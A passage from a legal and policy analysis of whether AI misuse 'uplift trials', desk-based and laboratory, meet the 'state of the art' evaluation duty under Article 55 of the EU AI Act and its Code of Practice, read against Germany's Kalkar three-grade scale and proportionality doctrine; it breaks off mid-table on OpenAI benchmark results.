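AI could speed up some of the preparation. An interviewee from an AI company suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents try out a task before people do, which would expose flaws in its design cheaply. This could work well for desk-based tasks, but testing with a software agent cannot show whether beginners will struggle with a pipette.

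### Burdens that money does not remove

Research on human participants normally needs approval from an ethics board, and later changes to the plan may need approval too. Active Site relaxed the rules on the second day of its trial because too few participants were passing the pipetting task required to move on. The ethics board approved this and every other amendment, and a separate committee reviewed the biological risks. A larger budget does not speed up these reviews, and a trial that used more dangerous material would give the committees more to consider.

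Laboratory safety also complicates the experiment. Active Site's participants worked in a laboratory at the second of four biosafety levels, which is suitable for moderately hazardous material. According to Active Site, they all had safety training online and in person, and trained safety officers supervised them throughout. But the staff had to protect beginners from accidents without teaching them the techniques.

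Trials also create information hazards, meaning that the knowledge they produce or give access to could help someone cause harm. To measure a model's full ability, researchers may have to give members of the public a version with fewer safeguards. Hong and colleagues let participants use the models only during sessions, on laptops and phones supplied by the study, and recorded how they used them. The European Commission expects developers to consider the security risks of giving evaluators this kind of access and to take precautions.

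Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing how much models help novices may draw attention to the possibility of misuse. They published anyway because they thought secrecy would hold back work on safeguards, and they left out any detail that could serve as instructions. This was a sensible compromise, but it makes the trial harder for other researchers to check or repeat.

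## How safety law grades the maturity of a method

Whether a developer has to bear these costs depends partly on how mature a method must be before the law can require it. German safety law grades the maturity of methods on a three-grade scale. The scale does not bind EU courts, but it helps in reading EU law, where "state of the art" has several competing definitions.

### The Kalkar scale

The scale gained its standing through a lawsuit over a nuclear power station. In December 1972, German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, which can produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to overturn the permit. Under the Atomic Energy Act, authorities could license a reactor only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. A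 higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, so the case went to Germany's constitutional court.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges reasoned that rigid rules would hold back technical progress and make people less safe, while an open formula lets authorities adjust safety measures as knowledge grows. They also compared the Act's formula with two less demanding ones. The judges took this three-step scale from the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer, and it has shaped German law ever since, according to Heselhaus's *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik* (2024), a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office.

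The lowest grade is the generally recognised rules of technology. According to the German justice ministry's guide to drafting laws, the *Handbuch der Rechtsförmlichkeit* (2024), a method reaches this grade if the prevailing opinion among the people concerned is that it achieves the law's aim, and if it has generally proved itself in practice. Legislators choose this grade where the hazard is fairly low or where experience has made it controllable. The Energy Industry Act, for example, applies it to electricity and gas installations.

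An authority or court that applies this grade only has to find out what most practitioners think. Lawyers disagree about whether a simple majority is enough or nearly everyone must agree. Published technical standards are the usual starting point, but KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, cites a 1998 ruling that national standards may reflect accepted practice or lag behind it. Accepted practice can also lag behind what engineers can do, which the constitutional judges saw as the grade's main drawback.

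The middle grade is the state of the art, in German *Stand der Technik*. The Federal Immission Control Act, Germany's main law on air pollution and noise, defines it as the stage of development at which the practical suitability of advanced methods appears assured. The method does not have to be in common use. Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice relies on the prevailing opinion of leading experts rather than ordinary practitioners. It says a method should have proved itself in practice or, failing that, should have passed a practical test if possible.

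The definition leaves room for argument about how much proof is enough. Heselhaus takes it to mean that someone has used the method successfully at least once, but finds it unclear whether a trial run is enough or a company in the industry must have used it, and whether use abroad counts. Authorities also have a harder job than at the lowest grade, because they have to work out for themselves which experts are right and cannot just count opinions.

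The Atomic Energy Act uses the highest grade, the state of science and technology. The Bundesministerium der Justiz reserves this grade for very high hazards and defines it by the most advanced methods, meaning those that leading scientists and engineers consider necessary based on the latest defensible findings, even if no plant has used them. Experts are most likely to disagree about the latest findings, so the authority often has to take sides in an unresolved scientific dispute.

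Suppose engineers develop a filter that removes more of a toxic gas from factory smoke than existing filters do. Once most factories have used it for years, it belongs to the generally recognised rules. It could reach the middle grade much earlier, after one factory has tested it successfully. At the highest grade, a factory might have to use the filter as soon as sound research showed that people nearby would otherwise be in danger, even if the filter existed only in a laboratory.

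### Precaution beyond what is feasible

In a passage that Heselhaus quotes, the constitutional judges went further and held that an operator held to the highest grade must take whatever precaution the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If that precaution is not yet technically feasible, the authority must refuse the licence.

This makes the highest grade different in kind from the other two. At the lower grades, an authority decides which existing methods the operator has to use, whereas at the highest it starts from the danger and works out what would be needed to control it, even if that does not exist. KAN summarises the highest grade as what is "technically feasible at the present time", which is hard to reconcile with the judges' words.

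The judges still allowed authorities to license a reactor when nobody could rule out future damage with certainty. The acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm grows. Operators have to take only the precautions scientifically shown to be necessary, so a researcher's untested proposal is not compulsory just because it is new.

Some scholars dispute that the three grades are distinct. According to Heselhaus, two saw too little difference between the lower two grades, and another saw no essential difference between any of them, since practitioners can hardly refuse to recognise a correct scientific finding. German courts have also confused the lower two grades. Neither objection has prevailed, and the second seems weak, because a finding can be correct for years before anyone turns it into a method that works outside a laboratory. The grades differ mainly in how much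 of that work must be complete.

### Where EU law brings in availability and cost

German environmental lawyers long held that cost was irrelevant to determining the middle grade. A company could still object that a measure was disproportionate, but this rarely helped when people's health was at stake. In a 2015 case that Heselhaus discusses, an authority wanted a poultry farm near homes to clean its exhaust air, although the official technical guidelines did not require this for such farms. The Federal Administrative Court held that the precautionary principle could justify measures beyond the state of the art. The judges did not consider it relevant that the farm might stop being profitable, because comparable new farms would have to meet the same requirement.

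EU law considers cost earlier, when deciding whether a method meets the standard at all. The Industrial Emissions Directive, which covers large factories and farms, requires the "best available techniques". Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice treats this phrase as a common EU term for the middle grade. Under the directive, the "best" techniques are those that protect the environment as a whole most effectively. A technique is "available" only if the industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking its costs and advantages into account, and the operator has reasonable access to it.

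Germany added a similar cost-benefit comparison to its Immission Control Act in 2001. Many environmental lawyers feared that this would weaken protection. Heselhaus disagrees, because the EU regularly updates its reference documents on the best techniques and authorities must also consider later improvements. The updates come about every ten or eleven years, and plants then have four years to comply. That cycle may suit cement works, but it would be too slow for AI evaluations because developers release new models so often.

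According to KAN, the official guide to the EU's Machinery Directive likewise says that manufacturers should use the most effective technical means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost, given the price of the machine and the seriousness of the possible harm. They are not expected to use solutions still in development.

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives the state of the art a weaker role. Organisations that handle personal data must adopt security measures "appropriate to the risk", considering the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the way they use the data and the risk to people. An organisation could therefore justify an older method if it was much cheaper and the risk was small.

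### Reading Article 55(1)(a)

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The provision names no other kind of test, and the Act does not define "state of the art".

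Reading "standardised" to mean that a standards organisation must have adopted the protocol is too narrow. That reading could be a serious obstacle to requiring any new method, because developers would never have to use one before such an organisation had approved it. Paragraph 2 lets providers rely on a code of practice until an official European standard is published, so legislators clearly expected the duty to apply before one existed. The Act also has a separate term, "harmonised standard", for standards that European organisations adopt at the Commission's request.

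"Standardised" is better read as meaning that a protocol sets out a fixed procedure other people could follow and repeat. This would include a well-documented method that no organisation has approved, but not a test improvised for a single model. Settled methods still meet this condition more easily than research at the very front of a field, which usually hasn't taken a stable form.

The phrase "reflecting the state of the art" applies to the protocols and tools. It prevents a developer from relying on an obsolete standard test, such as a benchmark on which every new model gets nearly full marks. It does not create a duty like the one in the Atomic Energy Act, where the latest science determines which precautions are necessary. If no adequate test for a danger exists yet, paragraph 1(a) does not require a developer to invent one or to withhold the model.

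Paragraph 1(b) may close part of this gap. It requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, and it doesn't mention standardised methods or the state of the art. A provider could therefore run every standard test and still breach the Act by ignoring a serious risk that those tests don't cover.

Unlike the GDPR, Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act does not list cost as a consideration, and it requires providers to evaluate "in accordance with" the protocols instead of merely taking them into account. These differences make the duty stricter, although the general principle of proportionality may still limit it. Article 8, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants, refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. Article 55 omits those two words, which suggests that a method for evaluating the most capable models does not need general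 acceptance.

The wording as a whole best fits the middle German grade. "Standardised" rules out methods that are still being developed, and because the wording omits "generally acknowledged", providers can't wait until everyone uses a method.

### Competing definitions of "state of the art"

Two documents connected with the AI Act define "state of the art", in very different ways. One is the Commission's request to the European standards organisations to write standards for AI, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). The request defines it as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and accepted as good practice. Under this definition, the state of the art need not include research that is "still in an experimental stage or with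 insufficient technological maturity".

This definition is less demanding than the middle German grade. Acceptance as good practice is close to the test for generally recognised rules, and "consolidated" findings have had time to settle. The request states only that the state of the art does "not necessarily" include the latest work, so experimental research is not always excluded. A developer could still cite the exclusion as a reason to leave out almost any method that researchers were still revising.

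The other document is the European Commission's Code of Practice, which defines three related terms in the glossary of its safety chapter. "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept at a given time as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. The "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". An "appropriate" measure is one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something more innovative than either.

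Under the Code, best practice depends on the opinion of a handful of developers, who could set it by their own habits or keep it low by all declining to adopt an expensive test. The state of the art has to go beyond best practice, so the developers' agreement does not limit it in the same way.

The table arranges the definitions roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Definition | What qualifies | Proof in practice | Whose opinion counts |
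|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology (Germany) | Methods that are widely accepted as suitable | Required, through general use | Most practitioners |
| State of the art (standardisation request) | Accepted good practice that rests on consolidated findings | Expected; experimental research need not count | Not specified |
| Best practice (Code) | The best accepted way to handle systemic risk at the time | Not specified | Providers of the most capable models |
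| State of the art (German middle grade) | Advanced methods whose practical suitability is assured | Required, or at least a successful test if possible | Leading experts |
| State of the art (Code) | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Not required | Not specified |
| State of science and technology (Germany) | Whatever the latest science shows to be necessary | Not required; the precaution may not be feasible yet | Leading scientists and engineers |

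The Code's state of the art is closer to the highest German grade than to the middle one, mainly because the Code places it at the forefront of research and does not require practical proof. The standardisation request, by contrast, does not require developers to use experimental research. A method that researchers had published but no developer had adopted could meet the Code's definition, but it would meet the middle German grade only if a practical test had shown that it worked.

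There are two reasons not to treat the Code's definition as identical to the highest grade. First, German courts and scholars also describe the middle grade as moving the legal standard to the front of technical progress, so the word "forefront" is weak evidence by itself. The Code's reference to the forefront of research as well as technology matters more. Second, the Code leaves room for "more innovative" methods above its state of the art, whereas the German scale has nothing above the state of science.

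Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authority must refuse a licence if a necessary precaution is impossible, whereas the Code's definition covers only methods that someone has at least begun to develop. The definition is also less strict about whether those methods work. Even at the highest German grade, experts must be confident that a method will achieve the law's aim, but a method can be at the forefront of research and later turn out to be useless. The Code addresses effectiveness separately, by requiring evaluations to have internal and external validity and to be reproducible.

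Signatories do not always have to use the state of the art. They recognise in the Code's introduction that appropriate measures will "often" require at least that level, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a simple benchmark showed beyond doubt that a small model knew nothing useful about weapons, the developer would not need a more advanced test. For some tasks the Code sets a fixed minimum, such as the requirement that signatories' elicitation techniques be "at least state-of-the-art". Signatories must also record why they chose a best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method, and give that record to the AI Office on request.

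### Which definition governs?

Neither the Commission's request to standards organisations nor the Code determines what Article 55 means. The Commission sent its request in 2023, before legislators had agreed on the rules for general-purpose models, and asked for standards on high-risk AI systems. The Code's definitions apply to terms "used in this Chapter". The glossary gives priority to definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act, but Article 3 does not define "state of the art". In a dispute, the EU's courts would interpret the phrase from its wording, context and purpose, and could treat both documents as evidence of how people understood it.

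The middle grade remains the most likely meaning for a provider that has not signed the Code, although an argument from purpose could support a stricter reading. German drafters choose a grade according to the hazard, and a biological attack could kill far more people than the pollution that the Immission Control Act is meant to control. But Article 55 uses one phrase for every systemic risk, including large-scale manipulation and cyberattacks as well as weapons. A court would also hesitate to ignore the word "standardised" just because the danger is great.

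The Code's definition determines what signatories have promised to do. Suppose all the leading developers use the same benchmark, but published research describes a better test. A provider that has not signed could argue that the benchmark is accepted good practice and still reflects the state of the art. A signatory could not make that argument where the Code requires at least the state of the art, because the Code defines the state of the art as beyond best practice.

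A signatory that falls short of the Code has not automatically broken the law. The EU AI Act lets providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also says providers may use other appropriate methods. A company can therefore avoid the Code's demanding definition by not signing, but it must then persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate. Officials will probably compare that approach with the Code, because it is the most detailed description of compliance they have published.

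These distinctions have mattered in practice since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's enforcement powers began. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can now request information, demand access to models and have them recalled. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signatories have agreed to read the Code together with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the Office could clarify or narrow the Code's definition without rewriting it. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to review the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to issue guidance on new developments in between.

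Official standards could eventually make the requirement less demanding. Providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. Standards organisations work by consensus and, as KAN explains, usually adopt a technology once it is stable and established on the market. If they used the definition in the Commission's request, or a similar one, providers could show compliance by following accepted good practice and would no longer have to work at the forefront of research, as the Code requires.

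American state laws avoid the problem by not setting a grade. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and how it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, likewise relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. A California developer may therefore comply by running only simple tests if that is all it promised, but it risks a penalty for skipping a demanding evaluation that its framework includes.

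## Where uplift trials fall on the legal scale

The term "uplift trial" covers a general method and two particular uses of it, and these have reached different grades. Randomised trials in general meet even the generally recognised rules of technology, the grade that demands the longest record of use. Desk-based trials of AI misuse have reached the middle grade as a way of measuring how much a model improves written work, though not as a way of measuring the danger of an attack. Laboratory trials of AI misuse still belong to the state of science. (The scale ranks how much a law demands, so a method that only the highest grade covers is the least mature.)

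### Three methods compared

Medical researchers established the randomised trial, and economists and social scientists have adopted it. CONSORT, a widely used checklist, sets out what a trial report should contain. A developer could not credibly claim that random assignment is still experimental. But the middle grade requires a method to suit its particular purpose, so a record in one field does not automatically carry over to another. A filter that has worked for years in a bakery might fail in a smelter. Uplift trials for misuse contain parts that medical trials rarely need, such as a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one. Paskov and colleagues consider the standard remedies largely adequate for only four of the nine problems practitioners described.

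| Test | Randomised trials in general | Desk-based misuse trials | Laboratory misuse trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven use | Decades, in many fields | At least ten biology studies, some of which influenced releases | One large trial and two pilots |
| Shared protocol | Yes, with reporting standards | Partly: some shared question sets and a published decision rule | No, but one detailed published design |
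| Reproducibility | Established practice, though many findings fail to replicate | Developers have repeated their own trials | Nobody has reported a repeat of the large trial |
| Acceptance among experts | General | Accepted as a method, disputed as evidence about attacks | Wanted by many experts, but they dispute the design |
| Availability to a developer | Easy | Consultancies can help to design tasks and grade plans | Possible, but few people know how to run one |

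An uplift trial works if it detects real uplift without reporting uplift that isn't there. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) similarly say that every AI evaluation should be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

Desk-based trials have some evidence of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found an effect far too large to be due to chance. In Amazon's trial, the uplift in radiological planning fell below the threshold after the company added safeguards. Both results are what a working instrument should produce. But nobody can carry out the plans to test them, so the specialists' estimates of success are projections, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The trials reliably measure how good a plan looks to experts, but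 the connection between that judgment and real attacks remains an assumption.

Nobody has yet shown that a laboratory trial detects uplift when it exists. Active Site showed that a team can run a large trial, keep the scorers blind and finish on time, but its main comparison was based on nine successes. A third group with a human tutor would be a useful check, but none of the three laboratory trials included one. Almost everyone would expect a tutor to help beginners, so if a trial missed that effect, its failure to find an effect from a model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

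Neither kind of misuse trial has a shared protocol. Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies from 2023 to 2026, including their own. Some use no statistical methods, while others use simple ratios or Bayesian models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets reporting criteria for benchmarks, but for uplift studies it only lists known problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, describes AI evaluation as having "virtually no established standards of best practice" and presents its 33 guidelines as a blueprint for setting some.

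Desk-based trials are closer to having a standard protocol. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from eight named benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, so another team could give many of the same questions to new participants. Amazon's framework specifies who may take part, which stages of an attack the plan must cover and what result counts as material. Other developers could follow that procedure with their own scenarios, so it comes close to a "standardised" protocol in the sense of Article 55(1)(a), even though no standards organisation has approved it.

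### Which trials meet the Code's standard of rigour

The Code of Practice also requires signatories to carry out evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility before placing a model on the market. Quicker checks during development are exempt. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives examples of how to show each quality but sets no pass marks. For internal validity, the examples include a large enough sample, adequate statistical power and blinded graders. For external validity, a developer can document how the test differs from the real world. For reproducibility, it can obtain peer review, have a third party repeat the work, or give the AI Office secure access to its data and methods.

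The definition of reproducibility refers to consistent results from "the same input data, computational techniques, code". This suits software better than trials with people, because a second group of novices will never produce exactly the same results as the first. A sensible reading is that the same procedure should give results that agree within their statistical uncertainty.

Most of the published misuse trials would fail on internal validity. RAND's trial, the Los Alamos pilot and the Anthropic trials with published group sizes had too few participants. OpenAI's trial was likely to miss a moderate benefit, and Meta's hacking trial could not separate the model's effect from the effect of practice.

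Amazon's trial comes closest to passing. At least two technical and two operational specialists scored each plan blind, and another specialist joined when the scores were far apart. The biological part compared 49 plans written with the model to 90 written without it. Groups of that size give about 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and less after correction for multiple comparisons, so the finding of no material biological uplift does not exclude a moderate benefit.

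The trial lacks a comparison group for revised plans, and it is also unclear how people were assigned to groups. Gupta and colleagues call the trial randomised, but in describing recruitment they say only that they tried to balance the groups by experience with language models. A regulator should ask them exactly how they assigned people. If the answer is satisfactory, the comparison of newly written plans would probably meet the Code's standard.

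The Active Site trial meets more of the Code's examples than any other trial, though statistical power is an exception. Hong and colleagues used a public source of random numbers for the random assignment, so outsiders can check that nobody tampered with the result. They also state that the trial satisfies CONSORT 2025 and describe in detail how the tasks differ from a real project.

The results for individual tasks are less reliable than the result for the whole sequence. Participants chose what to work on and had to pass some tasks before starting others, so a difference on one task could partly reflect these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of another problem in shared laboratories, where one person can contaminate equipment and spoil the next user's samples. Active Site put the two arms in separate rooms, so a single accident could have lowered the results of only one arm. Using more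 rooms, each with a small group, would make such accidents less likely to affect the comparison.

The Code requires evaluations to be free from shortcomings that could undermine the results. Whether low power is such a shortcoming depends on what a developer wants to prove with the trial. The trial had too little power to support the claim that models gave no help, but it can support the weaker claim that they did not have a very large effect. Mougan and colleagues also treat rigour as a matter of degree, to be judged case by case with advice from scientists.

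The trial by Zhang and colleagues would probably qualify as a test of written biology, despite having only ten participants for most of the questions. But neither it nor the Active Site trial could replace a developer's evaluation of its own model, because participants in both could use models from several companies. The Code also requires signatories to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could. Active Site's brief training probably drew out less than a determined attacker could.

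### State of the art or state of science?

The argument for classifying misuse trials as state of science is that there are few of them, they don't share a set of tasks, most have low statistical power, and experts disagree about how to interpret them and even what they are for. The Los Alamos paper *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that trials should aim for detailed measurements at many points in the work rather than a single statistical test of whether uplift occurred. It suggests that observing how people react to a model's errors could lead to new safeguards, such as refusing to give specific instructions for common laboratory machines.

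This is a good reason to collect more data, but it doesn't remove the need for a test. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards above a threshold has to decide whether its model has crossed it, and a detailed description of people's behaviour is not enough to decide that. Researchers can do both, as Active Site did when it recorded overall success as well as progress through 22 steps.

The argument for state of the art is that several organisations have run trials, the Code names "human uplift studies" as an example of an evaluation method, and Active Site has published a design that others can copy. The first point is strongest for desk-based trials, which RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Scale AI with SecureBio, and the UK government have all run. That is more practical testing than the middle grade strictly requires.

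The Code's mention of uplift studies is limited evidence of where they fall on the legal scale, because the same list mixes old and new methods, including question-and-answer sets, benchmarks and red-teaming, without grading any of them. The mention does show that the drafters considered uplift studies a real option for developers and not just a research proposal. But the list does not distinguish desk-based trials from laboratory trials, and experience with one is only partly relevant to the other.

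Hong and colleagues offer their step-by-step measures of progress as a "methodological template", and the pre-registered trial as a whole could serve as one too. But a method can be repeatable without giving the right answer. The registered main outcome proved uninformative, so a second team should copy the blinding and the measures of progress but choose a different sample size or main outcome.

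Desk-based trials have had enough practical testing for the middle grade, provided that developers use them to measure the quality of written work and recruit enough people. Laboratory trials have not had enough testing and fall below it. A successful practical test may be enough to move them up, so Active Site's planned repeat could do so if it has a large enough sample and gives a clear answer.

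Rarity alone would not justify either classification. A method can reach the middle grade before it is common, so the small number of laboratory trials does not exclude them. Rarity also does not put a method at the forefront, since some methods are rare because they work badly. Developers also influence how rare a trial is. If they all decline to run one, they cannot fairly cite its rarity as proof that it is immature. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) identified a similar circularity in the phrase "state of the art", because it was unclear whether technical standards had to follow the state of the art or determined it.

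### The same label, opposite consequences

If Article 55(1)(a) requires the middle grade, as seems most likely, the duty to use state-of-the-art protocols does not yet extend to laboratory trials, because their practical suitability is not assured. A developer that has not signed the Code would then have a good defence in arguing that these trials are still frontier research. The definition in the Commission's standardisation request, which Gipiškis and colleagues quote, leads to the same result.

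For a signatory, the same argument has the opposite effect. Signatories promise to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and under the Code "state of the art" means the forefront of research. A signatory that calls a laboratory trial "state of science", meaning frontier research, therefore places it among the methods it has promised to consider.

The positions of signatories and companies outside the Code also reverse for mature methods. Once the suitability of desk-based trials is assured, a company outside the Code has little excuse for ignoring them. But if the leading developers accepted desk-based trials as the best available method, the trials would become "best practice" under the Code, and a signatory might have to use a more advanced method.

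A signatory's better defence is that laboratory trials are not yet rigorous enough. If every trial it could afford had too little statistical power, running one might breach the Code's own requirement for internal validity. This defence has some merit, but it does not justify relying on benchmarks alone, because benchmarks have to meet the same standard. That standard includes external validity, and the Active Site result calls the external validity of benchmarks into question. A signatory that rejects laboratory trials as too uncertain still needs other evidence about what people can do with its model.

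One could also read "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" more narrowly, as letting a developer choose any method on the Code's list if it uses an advanced version, so that an excellent benchmark would be enough. The wording allows this, since the listed methods are only examples. But signatories must also choose methods that are appropriate for the risk. The Code describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Whether a model lowers those barriers depends on what people can do with it, which a test of the model alone measures only indirectly.

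The broader reading is therefore more convincing for a model that outscores experts. The Code allows a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, but a high benchmark score cannot rule it out. Under the broader reading, a signatory may still release a model without a laboratory trial, but it needs a reason connected with the risk, the quality of the evidence or the burden, and not just that the method is new.

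### Who decides what is at the forefront

The Code does not explain how to determine which methods are at the forefront. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state of the art should emerge from scientific debate among a wider group that includes academics, civil society and independent experts, rather than from developers' own practice. The memo comes from two policy research organisations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society.

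This follows from the Code's definitions, because a standard beyond what providers already accept needs approval from some other source. In a summary with the same title, The Future Society (2026) says that anyone can advance the state of the art if the evidence is sound, for example because other researchers have reviewed or reproduced it. A nonprofit such as Active Site could therefore raise the standard for much larger companies.

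Eder and colleagues suggest proportionality, availability and verifiability as criteria, based on EU legal precedent. Proportionality weighs a method's effectiveness against its burden. Availability means that providers could feasibly adopt the method. Partial disclosure of the method can be enough if publishing the details would be dangerous or make the test less effective. This suits trials whose tasks could leak or help an attacker.

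Desk-based trials easily meet the availability criterion. Laboratory trials also meet it in the technical sense, because Active Site used existing equipment and statistical methods. The shortage of people who can run one is a more serious obstacle, especially if several developers want a trial at once. The Code's rules on independent evaluators address a similar shortage. A signatory that searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator may go without one, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The same approach would make sense for laboratory trials, since a lack of staff does not make a model safer.

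Verifiability means independent experts can check the claims, which requires clear documentation and, for experiments, reproducible results. The Active Site trial is more verifiable than many desk-based ones. Its laboratory notebooks and chat records were complete enough for SecureBio and RAND to reanalyse the cloning task, whereas developers' reports often leave out basic details. Amazon's trial is in between. Its paper gives the decision rule and part of the scoring guide, but Amazon and its consultancy ran the trial themselves, and outsiders cannot inspect the plans.

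Under these criteria, how well a trial is documented matters as well as how established that kind of trial is. A well-documented laboratory trial could count as state of the art under the Code, while a desk-based trial that a developer summarises in a paragraph might not. This seems right for a regulator, which has to rely on the result without seeing the work. A developer could improve its position with little effort by giving the AI Office the protocol, the raw scores and the grading guide in confidence.

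The proposal has a practical weakness in this field because the expert community is so small that reviewers and trial organisers overlap. Statisticians and trial specialists from medicine could help, since they could judge the randomisation, power and analysis without knowing anything about weapons. Paskov and colleagues think the field makes far too little use of them.

Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to make the final assessment, with support from a scientific panel when experts disagree. Their memo has no legal force, and "state of the art" would remain a matter of judgement even if the Office adopted its criteria. The Future Society's summary also recommends a register of state-of-the-art methods, with restricted access to sensitive details. For uplift trials, a useful entry would treat desk-based and laboratory trials separately and specify the smallest effect each must be able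 to detect, so that developers know before they start whether a trial of eight people could be large enough.

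## Whether proportionality excuses a developer from running a trial

Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice requires uplift trials by name, so there may be no duty to excuse a developer from. Signatories promise state-of-the-art model evaluations under Measure 3.2 of the Code, which lists uplift studies only as one example of a method. The European Commission joins the items in that list with "and/or", so a signatory does not break its promise just by leaving one out.

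But the chosen methods must also be appropriate, which in the Code means suitable and necessary for the purpose. A signatory therefore doesn't need to run a trial if a cheaper method can show whether a model would help people build weapons, but Measure 3.2 in effect requires a trial if no other method can show this.

Signatories also benefit from a "presumption of conformity". Regulators treat following the Code as evidence of obeying the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that don't sign, as Meta announced it would not, lack this advantage. Their legal duty comes from Article 55 alone, which probably covers desk-based trials but not yet laboratory trials.

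### The test and the clauses behind it

EU courts usually examine proportionality in three steps. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it contributes to its aim, and necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well. Its burden must also not be excessive compared with its benefit. The principle limits what public authorities may demand, so a developer would normally use it to resist a request from the AI Office and could not use it to exempt itself.

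A well-designed trial easily passes the first step for a model that outscores experts, because it measures what people can do with the model. A very small trial may not pass. Shrinking a trial until it can't detect a dangerous effect doesn't make it proportionate, because the developer would still bear a burden and learn almost nothing.

Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which tells the AI Office what codes of practice should contain, requires measures for assessing systemic risks to be "proportionate to the risks" and to reflect their severity and probability. The measures must therefore be proportionate to the risk, not to the provider's budget. Article 56 mentions providers' size and capacity only for reporting commitments and performance indicators.

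The Code's recitals, which introduce it and guide its interpretation, take the same approach. Signatories should match their scrutiny of a model to its risks and need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. But they also accept that risk assessment deserves "significant investment of time and resources", which makes it harder for them to object to an assessment on cost alone.

Another recital recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, as is the case for uplift. A developer who argues that the evidence is too uncertain to justify a trial may therefore give the AI Office a reason to ask for more caution. The Future Society also thinks that uncertain or elevated risks justify more demanding measures, even at greater cost.

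The Code also makes the necessity step stricter. Ordinarily, a substitute has to be about as effective as the measure it replaces. Under the Code, a method below the state of the art will often have to rule out the risk conclusively. This rule is reasonable, though a developer might think it unfair to require a conclusive result from a benchmark when the trial it replaces might well be inconclusive. The rule lets a developer stop early when the answer is obvious and otherwise requires the best evidence available.

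The Code lets small firms comply in simpler ways. For example, they can send shorter reports to the AI Office and have one board member oversee risk instead of a committee. None of these provisions waives the evaluations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended several of the AI Act's concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. But the legislators wanted to preserve the Act's level of protection, so the extension is also weak support for skipping a safety test.

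The most useful relief is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A developer can claim this status by comparing its model with a reference model that is already on the market. The reference model must either predate the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about how it works. The new model must then meet three conditions:

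- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in its abilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

Developers of such models do not have to hire outside evaluators or update their reports every six months. They still have to run the benchmarks, but they do not have to repeat earlier assessments that remain appropriate, so they have a good reason not to run another uplift trial.

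### Can benchmarks or expert opinion replace a trial?

Benchmarks are the obvious substitute for a trial at the necessity step, because developers already run them. A very low score is informative, because a model that can answer almost no questions about a subject is unlikely to help someone learn it. High scores are harder to interpret, because novices in the Active Site trial showed no clear gain from using models that had outscored virologists on written questions.

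Benchmarks can also disagree about the same model. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks with many steps. In its safety documentation, OpenAI gives results for several biology tests:

| Test | Expert or human baseline | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above the baseline, as was the much older GPT-4o |
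| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile of PhD experts); 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert); 54% (experts' consensus) | Below both |

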